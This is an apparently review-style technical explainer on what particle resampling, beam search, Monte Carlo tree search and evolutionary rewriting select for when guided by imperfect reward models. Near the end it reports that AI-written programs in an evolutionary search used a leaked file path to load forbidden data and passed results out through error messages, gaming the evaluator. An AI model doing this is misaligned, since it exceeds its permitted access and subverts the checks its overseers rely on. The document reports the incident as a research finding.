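Particle resampling did best with every model, and the gains were largest for the general-purpose Llama models. On AIME 2024 it solved one or two more problems out of 30 than parallel beam search, which is too small a difference to mean much by itself. Puri and colleagues attribute the advantage to random resampling, which limits the damage from errors in the PRM.

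Golowich and colleagues checked whether an average gain hid losses on many individual problems by running particle resampling and best-of-32 100 times on each MATH500 problem with a small Qwen2.5 model. Particle resampling was at least as accurate on the vast majority of problems. In both methods, the PRM chose the final answer from the 32 candidates, so particle resampling included a round of best-of-n after its earlier selection.

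Golowich and colleagues then varied how sharply the weights depended on the PRM's scores, using ten of the problems and returning a random particle. Sharper weights often increased accuracy even though they moved the distribution of prefixes further from the ideal one. They suspect that sharper weights remove more of the wrong partial solutions but also lose some kinds of correct ones. A method can get full marks on mathematics problems with only one kind of correct solution, so its accuracy on them is weak evidence that it preserves other traits.

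The intermediate weights can come from the model's own confidence instead of a PRM. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) does this with models that fill in hidden tokens rather than writing from left to right. Using four particles instead of one raised the average score across four benchmarks from 49.3 to 52.1 for one model and from 51.9 to 56.4 for another. *Intrinsic Selection and Particle Resampling for Inference-Time Scaling Beyond Domain Verifiability* (2026) warns that such confidence scores are noisier than those of trained reward models. A single confident passage can lead the program to commit to an unfinished answer too early, so the paper's resampling procedure detects and prevents collapses in diversity.

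PRMs can cause the same problem. *Mitigating Premature Exploitation in Particle-based Monte Carlo for Inference-Time Scaling* compared PRM scores for the first 1,000 tokens of solutions with how often the base model finished those solutions correctly. The scores were consistently too high, and they differed more than such early text could justify. These excessive differences made the weights uneven and lowered the ESS, whereas overestimating every prefix equally would have done no harm. On AIME 2025, runs with a higher ESS were more accurate. That correlation doesn't show that low diversity caused the errors, since harder problems might produce both.

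The researchers tested the cause directly by preserving diversity and checking whether accuracy improved. They flattened the weights during the first half of the answer whenever the ESS fell to half of N or less. The next table shows accuracy on AIME 2025 for a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with its thinking mode switched off.

| Method | Up to 4,000 tokens | Up to 12,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
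| One answer | 6.7% | 16.6% |
| Best-of-n | 13.3% | 28.8% |
| Particle resampling | 20.0% | 26.6% |
| Particle resampling with flattened weights | 18.9% | 38.9% |

Flattening made little difference with short answers. With long ones, ordinary particle resampling was no better than best-of-n, while the flattened version solved about three more of the 30 problems than best-of-n. This fits the theory, in which each additional round of resampling removes more of the early variety. Flattening helps less as the number of particles grows, and it can't correct a PRM that consistently favours the wrong solutions.

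Ordinary resampling also produced shorter answers. With flattened weights, the answers fell into two groups, one short and one much longer, and ordinary resampling had mostly eliminated the longer group. In one example, ordinary resampling returned a wrong solution of 3,200 tokens, while the flattened version found a correct one of 5,400. Early commitment to simple approaches could explain the difference in length. Another possible cause is that the algorithm Puri and colleagues describe keeps finished answers in the population while it is still generating others. A finished answer with a high score can then repeatedly replace unfinished ones, which would favour short answers even if the PRM did not score them higher for being short.

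## What does beam search select for?

Beam search always keeps the highest-scoring partial answers, whereas particle resampling chooses which to keep partly at random. When the score is the model's own probability, beam search can favour short answers, as machine translation researchers found in the late 2010s.

### Beams scored by the model's own probabilities

Translation systems used beam search to look for the most probable translation of a sentence, and a wider beam searches more thoroughly. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019) shows that the most probable translations weren't the best ones for one English-to-German model. The model's BLEU score, which measures overlap with a human translation, peaked at a beam width of 10, and wider beams gave translations that were too short.

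Stahlberg and Byrne (2019), in *On NMT Search Errors and Model Errors*, found the most probable translation of each of the 2,169 sentences in a test set. This is possible because each added token lowers a translation's probability. A program can therefore abandon a partial translation as soon as it is less probable than a complete one already found.

| Search | BLEU | Length relative to human translation | Missed the most probable translation | Empty translations |
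|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beam of width 1 | 29.3 | 1.02 | 73.6% | 0% |
| Beam of width 10 | 30.3 | 1.00 | 57.7% | 0% |
| Exact search | 2.1 | 0.06 | 0% | 51.8% |

For more than half of the sentences, the most probable translation was empty. With a larger and better model, this was still true for 25.8 per cent of the sentences.

Suppose, for example, that a model ends its translation immediately with a probability of 0.001, and that a good translation has 20 tokens, each with a probability of 0.7. The good translation then has a probability of 0.7²⁰, or about 0.0008. The empty translation is more probable because the model divides the remaining 0.999 among an enormous number of texts. Sampling would return the empty translation about once in a thousand attempts, but exact search would return it every time, so its relative fitness is 1,000.

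A narrow beam usually avoids this problem by accident. A beam of width 10 drops the empty translation at the first step if ten other tokens are more probable than the end-of-sentence token. In a wider beam, the empty translation can survive, and it then keeps its score while every unfinished translation loses probability with each new token.

Developers often correct for length by dividing the log-probability by the number of tokens. On a subset of the sentences, Stahlberg and Byrne found that this brought the translations back to roughly the right length. With this correction, exact search scored 36.4 BLEU, slightly below the 37.0 of an uncorrected beam search of width 10. When they gave exact search the length of the human translation, its score rose to 37.9. Most of exact search's loss in BLEU therefore came from producing translations of the wrong length.

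Meister, Vieira and Cotterell (2020), in *If Beam Search is the Answer, What was the Question?*, argue that narrow beams work because they select for evenly spread surprisal, a useful trait other than probability. A token's surprisal is minus the logarithm of its probability. According to a hypothesis in cognitive science, people also prefer sentences that spread information evenly. In "the family that you cook for", for example, the optional word "that" spreads the information by marking the start of the clause before its content.

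For a beam of width one, they prove that the output maximizes

log p(y) − λ × sum over steps of (u − u_min)²

as λ grows without limit. Here u is the surprisal of the chosen token and u_min is the lowest surprisal available at that step. A similar formula covers wider beams. The penalty rules out accepting one very surprising token for the sake of a better total. The empty translation in the example makes exactly this trade, since it has one token with a surprisal of 6.9 nats instead of 20 tokens with 0.36 nats each.

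The theorem is nearly a restatement of the algorithm, because an unlimited penalty on any departure from the locally best choice leaves only locally best choices. The experiments are better evidence. Exact search with such penalties did about as well as beam search, and translations with more even surprisal had higher BLEU scores. But weakening the penalty also brings back translations that are too short, so the correlation doesn't show that evenness itself makes a translation better.

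### What a hard cut-off does

A verifier's scores don't necessarily fall as an answer grows, so guiding the beam with a verifier can remove the bias towards short answers, but the beam still has a hard cut-off. Suppose it keeps the best four of 16 partial solutions, and the fourth and fifth score 0.701 and 0.700. The fourth has a relative fitness of four and the fifth has a relative fitness of zero. With resampling in proportion to score, their fitness would differ by only about 0.1 per cent.

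Beam search gives every partial solution above the cut-off the same number of continuations, whether its score is 0.95 or 0.701. REBASE instead gives more continuations to partial solutions with higher scores. Hooper, Kim and colleagues (2025) compared the two methods in *ETS* and found that REBASE kept more varied solutions and was more accurate. In their comparison, the solutions that ordinary beam search kept came from only a few earlier partial solutions, and it lost accuracy even when the beam was wide.

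Selecting at every step can also change traits much more than best-of-n does. Suppose each solution has ten steps with independent, equally variable lengths, and total length has a standard deviation of 150 tokens. The verifier's score for a solution is the sum of its step scores, and each step's score has a correlation of 0.3 with that step's length. If lengths and scores are normally distributed, best-of-16 makes solutions about 80 tokens longer on average, as before.

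Now suppose a beam of width one samples 16 possible next steps and keeps the best, at each of ten steps. The length of a single step has a standard deviation of 150/√10, or about 47 tokens, so each selection adds about 25 tokens. The total increase is about 250 tokens, and the search generates the same number of steps as best-of-16. With T steps, the increase is √T times as large as under best-of-n.

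The same factor applies to every trait in this model, including quality. If the verifier's score correlates at 0.6 with quality at each step, quality also rises 3.2 times as far as under best-of-16. Wanted and unwanted changes are both larger, but the ratio between them stays the same. A wider beam selects less strongly in each round because it also keeps candidates below the best.

### How often does a dead end outrank every viable prefix?

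Scoring errors do more damage when they make the search discard every partial solution that could have succeeded. Joo and Klabjan (2026), in *Mitigating Over-Optimization in PRM-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning by Optimizing the Guide*, prove a lower bound on the probability of this. They call a partial solution, or prefix, viable if some continuation of it reaches the correct answer, and a dead end otherwise. They model each PRM score as the prefix's true value plus a fixed bias and an independent, normally distributed error with standard deviation σ.

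Suppose a round has m viable candidates and d dead ends, and the beam keeps only the highest-scoring one. Let Γ be the largest lead that any viable candidate has over any dead end before the random errors. Then for any number λ,

chance of keeping a dead end ≥ Φ(λ/σ)^m × [1 − Φ((Γ + λ)/σ)^d]

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal draw lies below z. The term in front of the brackets is the chance that no viable candidate has an error above λ. The term in brackets is the chance that at least one dead end has an error above Γ + λ. When both happen, a dead end has the highest score. Since the bound holds for every λ, one can choose the value that makes it largest.

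For a beam of width w, the term in brackets becomes the chance that at least w dead ends have errors above Γ + λ, because dead ends have to fill every place in the beam. The table applies the formulas to 16 candidates with Γ equal to σ. The last column gives the actual chance of losing every viable candidate if all viable candidates have the same value and all dead ends are exactly one σ lower.

| Viable candidates | Beam width | Lower bound | Actual chance |
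|---|---|---|---|
| 4 of 16 | 1 | 14% | 33% |
| 4 of 16 | 4 | 0.7% | 3% |
| 1 of 16 | 1 | 49% | 74% |
| 1 of 16 | 4 | 23% | 39% |

A weak base model makes beam search more likely to discard every viable candidate, because it supplies fewer of them and more dead ends that might score well by chance. A wider beam lowers this risk because more dead ends must have large scoring errors at the same time to fill it. But when only one of 16 candidates is viable, even a beam of width four drops it 39 per cent of the time.

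The risk grows with depth, because a beam with only dead ends left can't recover. If every round offered four viable candidates out of 16, a beam of width one would have only a 2 per cent chance of still being viable after ten rounds, while a beam of width four would have about a 75 per cent chance. Joo and Klabjan assume that errors shrink as a solution nears its end, which would make the early rounds the riskiest.

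Sampling more candidates makes a viable one more likely to appear, but it also makes a large error on some dead end more likely. Joo and Klabjan conclude that more computation may not solve the problem. In the example, it helps a little. With 16 viable candidates out of 64 and a width of one, the chance of keeping a dead end falls from 33 to 22 per cent. Independent normal errors can therefore explain why beam search often fails, but not, in this example, why a larger search would do worse than a smaller one.

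Errors shared by several prefixes are a better explanation. If a PRM overrates a flawed idea, every candidate with that idea gets the same undeserved bonus, and these candidates can fill even a wide beam. The large benefit of width in the table depends on the errors being independent. Joo and Klabjan acknowledge this limit and treat shared errors separately with maximin search, which keeps high-scoring prefixes that differ from one another.

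The definition of a dead end is also too strict for text. A model can write a wrong line and then start again, so almost any prefix has some continuation that reaches the correct answer. In practice, a dead end is a prefix from which the model rarely recovers. Losing all the better prefixes therefore makes a correct answer much less likely, but not always impossible.

### Larger beams in experiments

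Yu, Li and Wang (2025), in *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning*, compared verifier-guided beam search with independent sampling on GSM8K and MATH. They used two 7-billion-parameter models, Mistral and DeepSeekMath, and guided the beam with either a PRM or a value model, which estimates the chance of finishing correctly. They compared the b complete solutions from a beam of width b with b independent ones, measuring coverage, the share of problems for which at least one of the b solutions was correct.

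With one solution per problem, PRM-guided search on GSM8K led independent sampling by more than 20 percentage points. By 16 solutions it had fallen behind, and at 32 it was about 5 points lower. On MATH, search with the value model fell behind at four solutions and was about 20 points lower at 32, while PRM-guided search ended nearly 30 points behind. Beam search considered eight candidate steps for every one it kept, so it generated more text than independent sampling and still fell behind.

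High coverage requires variety as well as accuracy. Suppose one opening in ten always leads to a correct answer and the others never do. Thirty-two independent solutions include a correct one 97 per cent of the time. If all 32 solutions from a beam share one opening, and the verifier selects a good opening 60 per cent of the time, coverage is 60 per cent. But a solution chosen at random from the beam is also correct 60 per cent of the time, compared with 10 per cent for an independent solution. Lower coverage matters most where a program can check whether an answer is correct, as in formal theorem proving. Where a learned scorer chooses the answer, the beam may still give better answers.

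To find out why the searches failed, Yu and colleagues completed each partial solution 4 times for GSM8K and 16 times for MATH, and counted it as valid if any completion reached the correct answer. In searches with the value model at width 8, between 77 and 89 per cent of failures happened because the model had written valid partial solutions but the verifier ranked them all too low to keep. In the rest, the model had failed to write any valid partial solution at some step. The verifier most often rejected every valid candidate when there were few of them, as Joo and Klabjan's bound would suggest.

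Yu and colleagues also tested the first round alone, with up to 256 candidates. As the number of candidates rose, more problems had at least one valid candidate, but the beam's chance of keeping a valid one improved only slightly, stopped improving or fell. Shared errors could explain a fall, which would be hard to explain by independent errors alone.

Selection rounds on MATH were more likely to keep a valid candidate when the hard cut-off was replaced with random sampling, weighted by a softmax of the scores. The improvement was 2.8 percentage points at a temperature of 0.1 and 6.1 points at a temperature of 10, where selection was nearly uniform. Near-random selection did better than ranking, which suggests that the top-ranked candidates often failed together. These figures are for single rounds and don't measure the accuracy of the final answers.

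Snell and colleagues measured the accuracy of the final answer. With small budgets, beam search was clearly better than best-of-n. As the budget grew towards 256 generations, the advantage shrank, and beam search often fell behind. They also sorted the questions into five levels by how often the base model solved them. On the two easiest levels, beam search became less accurate as the budget grew, while best-of-n did not. On the next two levels, beam search was consistently better than best-of-n, and on the hardest level no method helped much.

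Yu and colleagues found the opposite pattern, with search falling furthest behind on harder problems. For DeepSeekMath with the value model, the gap at 32 solutions grew from 3 points on the easiest level of MATH to 24 on the hardest. The different measures can explain this. On easy problems, 32 solutions from either method nearly always include a correct one, so coverage can differ only slightly. Accuracy can still fall on these problems because, when almost all candidates are correct, differences in score mostly reflect other traits, and a stronger search selects for those traits.

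Snell and colleagues give examples of such traits. Some searches produced solutions that ended in repetitive steps with little information, and others produced solutions only one or two steps long. The PRM evidently gave high scores to both, despite their opposite effects on length. These are individual cases, so they don't show how common either fault was.

Lookahead search generally did worst at the same budget, even though it scores each step after a short preview of what follows, which should in principle make the scores more accurate. Snell and colleagues suggest that the previews used computation that could have gone into more candidates, and that a more powerful search exploits the PRM's errors more. Their comparison doesn't separate the two explanations.

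The effect of budget also varies between studies. Joo and Klabjan compared PRM-guided beam search with best-of-n for two small models on four mathematics benchmarks. With 16 candidates, beam search was better in one of the eight comparisons, worse in six and equal in one. With 64, it was better in four, worse in three and equal in one. These results don't support a general rule that beam search is best at small budgets, though many of the differences were small.

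### Proofs for and against beam search

Beam search can fail even when every score is exactly right. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, prove this with an example in which a model writes a sequence of zeros and ones at random. With 20 digits, the rewards are as follows:

- 1/512 for any sequence that starts with 1,
- 1 for a sequence that starts with 0 and has zeros in all of its last ten places,
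- 0 for every other sequence.

The score of a prefix is its continuation value, the average reward if the model finishes it without further selection. A prefix that starts with 1 has a value of 1/512. During the first ten digits, a prefix that starts with 0 has a value of 1/1,024, the probability that its last ten digits will all be zeros, so it ranks below every prefix that starts with 1. There are 512 ten-digit prefixes that start with 1, so a beam of width 512 or less drops every prefix that starts with 0 by the tenth digit and ends with a reward of 1/512. Sampling complete sequences in proportion to their rewards would give an average reward of at least one third.

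The scores are correct if the model continues alone, but beam search keeps selecting. If it had kept the right opening, it could have picked out the zeros one at a time. If each prefix's score were instead the best reward reachable from it, a beam of any width would find a reward of 1. Developers rarely have such scores, because finishing a prefix several times gives an estimate of its average reward but may never produce its best continuation. Rohatgi and colleagues note that beam search does better than sampling in other cases.

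This kind of failure depends on partial rewards. If answers are only right or wrong, the value of a prefix is the chance of finishing correctly, which is the average of the values one token later. At least one next token must therefore have a value as high as the prefix. If beam search scores every next token, it always keeps the highest value, so its best value never falls. A complete answer has a value of 0 or 1, so the search must end with a correct answer if the model can write one at all. When beam search fails on mathematics problems with a known answer, the cause must then be errors in the scores or good steps that the model didn't sample.

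He, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *Provable Test-Time Scaling for Beam Search in LLM Reasoning*, identify conditions under which beam search needs far fewer samples than best-of-n. Their method scores beams by the model's own probabilities, then uses a reward model to choose among the complete answers. The program can sample tokens but can't read their probabilities, so it estimates each probability by how often a token appears among N samples. They assume a single best answer, L tokens long. Let C be the inverse of the smallest probability the model gives to any token in that answer, so C is 5 if that probability is 0.2.

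In this setting, He and colleagues construct a case in which ordinary beam search loses the best answer at least half the time unless N exceeds C²/16. Rare tokens cause these losses. A token with a probability of one in 10,000 that appears once in 100 samples looks as if it had a probability of one in 100, and enough of these overestimates can push the right prefix out of the beam. Their modified version ignores tokens whose share of the samples is below a threshold, so the number of samples it needs per prefix grows almost in proportion to C if other quantities stay fixed.

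As answers get longer, the number of tokens needed to find the best one grows exponentially for best-of-n but only polynomially for a filtered beam. Suppose the best answer has ten tokens, each with a probability of 0.2. The answer then has a probability of about one in 9.8 million, so best-of-n needs about 29 million answers, or 290 million tokens, for a 95 per cent chance of drawing it. By He and colleagues' bound, a filtered beam of width two needs about 2 million tokens to keep the answer with the same probability, if the condition below holds with κ = 0.1.

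The condition, called prefix competitiveness, is that at every length t, the opening of the best answer must be at least e^(κt) times as probable as any other opening of that length, for some positive κ. This is a strong requirement because it applies even to openings that differ only in their last token, so each token of the best answer must be the most probable one at its position. With κ = 0.1, the 40th token must be at least 55 times as probable as any alternative. A program that could read the model's probabilities would find the best answer without search, by taking the most probable token each time.

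He and colleagues give an example without the condition, in which a beam of width one loses the best answer at least three quarters of the time, however many samples it draws. The empty translations show the same mismatch between probability and quality in practice. The proof therefore supports likelihood-scored beams only where the model already ranks the right answer first at every step.

Keeping the best answer in the beam also doesn't guarantee that it will get the highest score from the reward model. The bound on the final loss in He et al. includes the term 2 × √C̄ × ε, where C̄ is the inverse of the best answer's total probability and ε is the reward model's root-mean-square error on the base model's answers. In the ten-token example, an error of 0.001 makes this term about 6. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so the bound guarantees nothing. Their lower bound shows that in some cases the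 loss grows in proportion to √C̄ × ε. Neither a wider beam nor more samples per prefix reduces this term.

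## What does tree search select for?

Monte Carlo tree search keeps every branch it has opened and varies only how often it returns to each one, whereas beam search can't recover a partial sequence it has dropped. *Efficient Selectivity and Backup Operators in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, a 2006 paper on the board game Go, describes the aim as searching the best-looking moves more deeply and spending less time on bad ones.

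### Visits as fitness

When the search reaches a node, it takes the branch with the highest total of

Q + c × √(log n / m)

where Q is the branch's average score, m and n count the visits to the branch and to the node, and c is a constant. Each visit lowers the branch's bonus, so over time the totals move closer together, as simulations in *Accelerating Monte-Carlo Tree Search with Optimized Posterior Policies* (2026) show for a rule of this kind. If they all reach the same level α, then

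m = c² × log n / (α − Q)²

The branches were sampled from the model, so choosing among them at random would visit each equally often. A branch's relative fitness is therefore its share of the visits multiplied by the number of branches. Weighting the branches by visits shifts the average of any trait by that trait's covariance with this fitness. The strength of selection depends on the size of the gaps between scores. Multiplying every score by ten has the same effect as dividing c by ten, which makes selection much stronger, but it would change nothing in best-of-n.

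AlphaZero, a program that learned to play chess and Go, multiplies the bonus by the probability p that its neural network gave the move before the search. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* (2020) shows that a branch's relative fitness, its share of visits divided by p, is then close to

w = λ / (α − Q)

where λ shrinks roughly as one over the square root of the number of visits. A hundred times more visits make λ about ten times smaller and selection correspondingly stronger. These shares maximize the average score minus λ × KL(p ‖ q), where q is the distribution of visits. Reinforcement learning usually penalizes KL(q ‖ p) instead, with p and q the other way round, and that penalty leads to an exponential tilt. The penalty in tree search becomes infinite if a branch that p allows has no share at all, so no branch ever drops out completely.

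### Averages and maxima

In the backup step, a branch's value is usually the average of the scores it has received. Some programs use the highest score instead.

Suppose a problem has two openings. Every answer that starts with opening A scores 0.7. With opening B, nine answers in ten score 0.5, and the tenth scores 0.95 because it contains a particular mistake that the reward model overrates. The table gives the visits to each branch when c is 0.5. The figures for the maximum assume that the search finds an overrated answer early.

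| Backup | Value of A | Value of B | Visits to A and B, n = 100 | Visits to A and B, n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 0.70 | 0.545 | 84 and 16 | 956 and 44 |
| Maximum | 0.70 | 0.95 | 9 and 91 | 20 and 980 |

Ranking branches by their average score favours the branch that is good on the whole, while ranking them by their maximum favours the branch with one overrated answer. But if the answer scoring 0.95 were really the best one, the maximum would be the better guide. *Beyond Games* (2023), a review of tree search with neural networks, describes this problem. Without an opponent, one good solution is enough, and averaging it with weak neighbours can hide it. One group of researchers found that their search usually returned a worse solution than the best one it had come across.

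*A Unified Perspective on Value Backup and Exploration in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (Dam, D'Eramo and colleagues, 2022) proposes a compromise between the average and the maximum, because averages tend to underestimate a node's value and maxima to overestimate it. Its power mean raises each score to the power k (p in the paper), averages the results and takes the k-th root. With k = 1 this is the ordinary average, and as k grows it approaches the maximum. In the example, B overtakes A between k = 7 and k = 8, as B's value rises from 0.69 to 0.72. The best choice of k depends on whether unusually high scores are deserved, which we can't tell from the scores alone.

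Ordinary averaging also gives less protection as the search continues. The average is over visits, and within B the search again visits the higher-scoring sub-branches more often. Once the tree is deep enough to contain the overrated answer as its own node, most visits to B go there, and B's average rises towards 0.95. As Dam and colleagues recount, Kocsis and Szepesvári proved in 2006 that the selection rule converges on the optimal choice, which with a flawed scorer is the choice that is optimal by the flawed scores. The first row of the table holds only while visits to B still produce fresh answers from the base model.

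### Choosing the final answer

A search also needs a rule for what to return. According to *Dynamic Resource Allocation for Ensemble Determinization MCTS* (2026), game programs usually play the most-visited move. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) mentions the move with the highest win rate as an alternative. A program that writes text can also return the highest-scoring complete answer anywhere in the tree.

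In the example with average backup and 100 visits, the first two rules choose A. The third probably chooses an answer from B, because 16 visits to B have about an 80 per cent chance of producing at least one overrated answer, which then beats everything in A. The third rule is best-of-n among the answers that the tree has produced, so it can undo the protection that averaging gave.

*DyRo-MCTS* (2025) compared the first two rules on job-shop scheduling, where a program decides which job each machine should do next. Choosing the most-visited action worked significantly better than choosing the one with the highest value, probably because a few rare, very high rewards distorted the averages.

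Visit counts respond slowly to new information. *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization* treats this as a defect when the budget is small, because a search may need many more visits before its counts reflect a promising discovery. It instead calculates the ideal shares directly from the current values, which did better than AlphaZero on Atari games and continuous control tasks, where the environment supplies the true reward. But with a learned reward model, the delay can be useful, because after 100 visits B would need about 70 more in a row to overtake A, and each would probably lower B's average again.

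### A comparison with best-of-8

*Limits of PRM-Guided Tree Search for Mathematical Reasoning with LLMs* (Cinquin, Pleiss and Kristiadi, 2025) tested these methods on 23 sets of mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as the base model and the PRM released with it for scoring. Its tree search backed up the average PRM score of complete answers only. The paper also tested greedy best-first search, which always extends the unfinished solution in the tree with the highest PRM score.

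| Method | Mean accuracy | Tokens generated | Steps per solution | Reached a final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8 | 72.7% | 82 million | 9.7 | 98.2% |
| Beam search, width 4 | 71.9% | 210 million | 9.4 | 96.5% |
| Monte Carlo tree search | 71.2% | 894 million | 8.8 | 97.8% |
| Greedy best-first search | 46.0% | 652 million | 5.3 | 52.7% |

The first three methods didn't differ significantly in accuracy, although Monte Carlo tree search generated 11 times as many tokens as best-of-8. Tree search had a slightly lower average than best-of-8 only because of MMLU-STEM, a set of multiple-choice science questions, where it scored 31.7 per cent and best-of-8 scored 74.0. Without that set, the averages are 73.0 per cent for tree search and 72.6 for best-of-8. On the two AIME sets, tree search solved 15 of 60 problems and best-of-8 solved 9, which suggests an advantage for tree search,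 but 60 problems are too few to be confident.

Greedy best-first search failed mostly by not finishing its answers. A short prefix has fewer steps that could be wrong, so it may score higher than a nearly complete solution, and the search then keeps going back to the beginning. Adjusting the scores to favour longer prefixes raised the share of finished answers only to 57.1 per cent.

The correlation between PRM scores and the correctness of the final answer was about 0.5 near the end of a solution and 0.37 ten steps earlier. Cinquin and colleagues conclude that the PRM is less reliable further from the end, and that tree search does badly because it depends on these early scores. This explanation fits the finding that Monte Carlo tree search, which ignored the early scores, had the best average rank among the tree methods. But the fall in correlation is weaker evidence against the PRM than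 it seems, because even a perfect PRM would predict the outcome less well ten steps earlier, when the model hasn't yet made the mistakes that will decide it.

Complete solutions give better evidence against the PRM. At least one of the eight samples was correct on 79.8 per cent of problems, so the PRM often ranked a wrong solution above a right one. The most common answer among the eight, chosen without the PRM, was correct on 71.4 per cent of problems. The PRM's scores therefore added little to best-of-8 and gave a more elaborate search little useful information.

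The tree methods also returned shorter solutions. Every version of best-of-8 has the same figure of 9.7 steps, even though some select different answers, so this is probably the average over all eight samples. If so, Monte Carlo tree search solutions were about 9 per cent shorter than the base model's, and the selected best-of-8 solutions might have been shorter too. The figures don't show whether the PRM preferred short solutions or the search finished them more easily.

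In this experiment, tree search had the larger budget and still didn't beat best-of-n, which is good evidence that it doesn't automatically make better use of a PRM. The experiment can't show how either method's performance changes as the budget grows. Eight samples are too few to reveal a late decline in best-of-n, and 894 million tokens would have been enough for roughly best-of-87. The experiment also covers only one base model and one PRM. Cinquin and colleagues expect similar results from PRMs with similar faults, which is reasonable, but a PRM that judged early steps well could change the outcome.

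### Going back to correct a mistake

Small errors in a verifier can add up over a long answer. Rohatgi and colleagues give an example in which a model writes *a*, *b* or *c* with equal probability at each step, and an answer is valid if it contains no *c*. The verifier is exact except that it scores any prefix ending in *a* slightly too high. Suppose the error is 10 per cent, and a program samples each letter in proportion to its probability times the score of the resulting prefix. The letter *a* then appears 52.4 per cent of the time instead of 50. Answers of 400 letters contain 209.5 *a*'s on average instead of 200, a shift of almost one standard deviation. Every answer is still valid, so an accuracy test would not detect the change.

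Their remedy is a random walk that moves through the tree of partial answers and can delete text as well as add it. The walk generalizes an algorithm that Sinclair and Jerrum published in 1989 for sampling solutions to logical and counting problems.

1. Start with an empty answer.
2. Give each possible next step a weight equal to its base-model probability times the score of the longer prefix.
3. Give deletion of the last step a weight equal to the score of the current prefix.
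4. Choose one of these moves at random, in proportion to the weights.
5. Repeat for a fixed number of moves. Return the answer if it is complete, and otherwise start again.

(In the version they analyze, the walk also stays where it is half the time, for technical reasons.)

If the verifier overrates a prefix, the walk enters it too often, but the same high score also makes the walk more likely to step back, and the two effects cancel. Let P(s) be the base model's probability of writing prefix s, and V(s) the verifier's score for it. In the long run, the walk moves from the previous prefix to s as often as it moves back, at a rate proportional to P(s) × V(s). A complete answer y connects only to the prefix just before it, so the walk visits y in proportion to P(y) × V(y). The scores of earlier prefixes therefore don't affect the relative frequencies of complete answers. Particle resampling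 with ratio weights has the same target but needs many particles to get close, whereas a single walk can correct for overrated prefixes by stepping back.

If every prefix score is within a factor of 1 + ε of its ideal value and the final scores are exact, the number of moves needed grows roughly as H² × (1 + ε)⁴ for answers of H steps. Scores that are wrong by a factor of two multiply the bound by 16, whatever the length of the answer. Many walks stop on an unfinished answer, and repeating them raises the total to about H³. Backtracking can't correct the final score, so if a reward model overrates flattering answers at the end, the walk will return them too often.

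Rohatgi and colleagues tested the method on small tasks. In one, a model with half a billion parameters wrote test cases for a Python function, and a program checked the finished ones exactly. Sampling without backtracking distorted the distribution of test-case lengths, and backtracking reduced the measured error in that distribution by about a quarter, from 92.2 to 69.8. Both methods were about equally accurate on the mix of data types. In another task, the model had to write sentences without the letter e, and a language model judged the sentences written with backtracking more coherent. These gains mostly required extra computation, and the sentences were only 32 tokens long, so the method's practical value for long reasoning is still unknown.

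### Proofs that a computer can check

Tree search has a more dependable final score in formal mathematics. In Lean, a programming language for proofs, a computer checks every step. Lean would reject the overrated answer in branch B, and the search would continue. Errors in the guiding score can then waste time or make the search miss a proof, but they can't make it accept a wrong one. Because one proof is enough, a rule that returns the best result found is also safe.

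*IneqAgent* (2026), a system for proving inequalities, guides its search partly with a language model's fallible judgment of whether a step has simplified the remaining goals. This judgment has the same weight as a second score based on Lean's checks and features of the proof text. Only Lean's checks determine whether the proof is complete. Lean can accept a file with gaps if the writer marks them with a placeholder, so the system runs two checks. The first allows placeholders in unfinished proofs. The second rejects them, because a search that used only the first check would select for proofs with convenient gaps.

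*Reap* (2026) runs the whole search inside Lean and adds a proposed step to the tree only if Lean can execute it. This excludes invalid steps before the learned value function, which estimates how much work remains, affects the search.

A checker like Lean accepts any correct proof, so which one the search finds depends on other factors, such as the reward. *NanoProof* (2026) gives each proof a reward of minus its depth. When a step splits a goal into parts that all need proofs, the depth is the length of the longest chain. A proof that splits into ten parts of three steps each therefore gets a higher reward than a single chain of eight steps, although it is almost four times as long. This reward favours shallow proofs, which needn't be short or easy to read. Lean also doesn't check whether the formal statement expresses what the user meant to prove.

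Researchers have used AlphaZero-style search with Lean since 2022, according to *Bourbaki* (2025). The search component of *Aristotle* (2025) can by itself prove many difficult problems at university and Olympiad level. This is the strongest practical case for tree search, and it fits the theory, because an exact checker removes the errors that hard selection would otherwise exploit. But success on hard problems doesn't show how much the tree search contributed. Measuring that would require comparing it with independent attempts that use the same model, checker and budget.

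### Searches that rewrite whole answers

In some searches, the model revises complete answers over many generations instead of extending prefixes. A revision can change or delete any part of its parent, so the transmission term of the Price equation can be larger than the selection term and have the opposite sign. Suppose selection lowers the average program length by two lines per generation, while each rewrite adds five. The programs then grow by three lines per generation on average, even though the score penalizes length.

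In *AgenticEvolve*, Peng, Lan and colleagues (2026) measured how much the rewriting matters. Their system runs three populations of programs, called islands, in parallel. On each island, a language model edits a program, submits it for scoring and sees the result. Between submissions, the model can run its own experiments, for example to find out where the current program wastes space. A comparison version had the same scoring, archive and exchange of programs between islands, but couldn't run experiments. Any difference between the two versions therefore began with how the model rewrote programs, although selection then acted on different programs.

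One task was to pack items into bins as they arrived, scored by how many more bins a program used than a theoretical minimum. Both versions submitted 90 programs per run, with five runs for each of three language models. The average excess was 3.4 to 4.5 per cent with experiments and 5.5 to 6.3 per cent without. Better rewriting improved the result under the same selection rules, but it also used several times as much computation.

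Unlike prefixes, ideas can also move between lineages. In the packing and scheduling runs, the model submitted 215 programs after reading one from another island, and 36 were exact copies of a program it had read. Of the 215, 169 improved the island's best score, but Peng and colleagues note that this doesn't prove the exchange caused the improvement.

Copying can also spread an exploit. In an early run on an equation-discovery task, the version without experiments wasn't supposed to access the data. An error message revealed a file path, and later programs used it to load the data and return calculations through their own error messages. Copying then spread the constant they found to the other two islands. The researchers closed the loophole and repeated the runs. This resembles the adversarial form of Goodhart's law, and it was possible because the model received the evaluator's responses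 and could adapt its next program to them. In best-of-n, the model writes every candidate before receiving any scores.

The rule for choosing a final equation caused a different problem. The researchers applied it to several systems on 12 problems with known answers. It kept the equations with the best trade-offs between error and size, discarded those with more than 1.5 times the lowest error, and chose the one with the highest score. An equation's score was its reduction in log error per added symbol compared with the next smaller equation. The smallest equation had no smaller one to compare with, so its score was zero.

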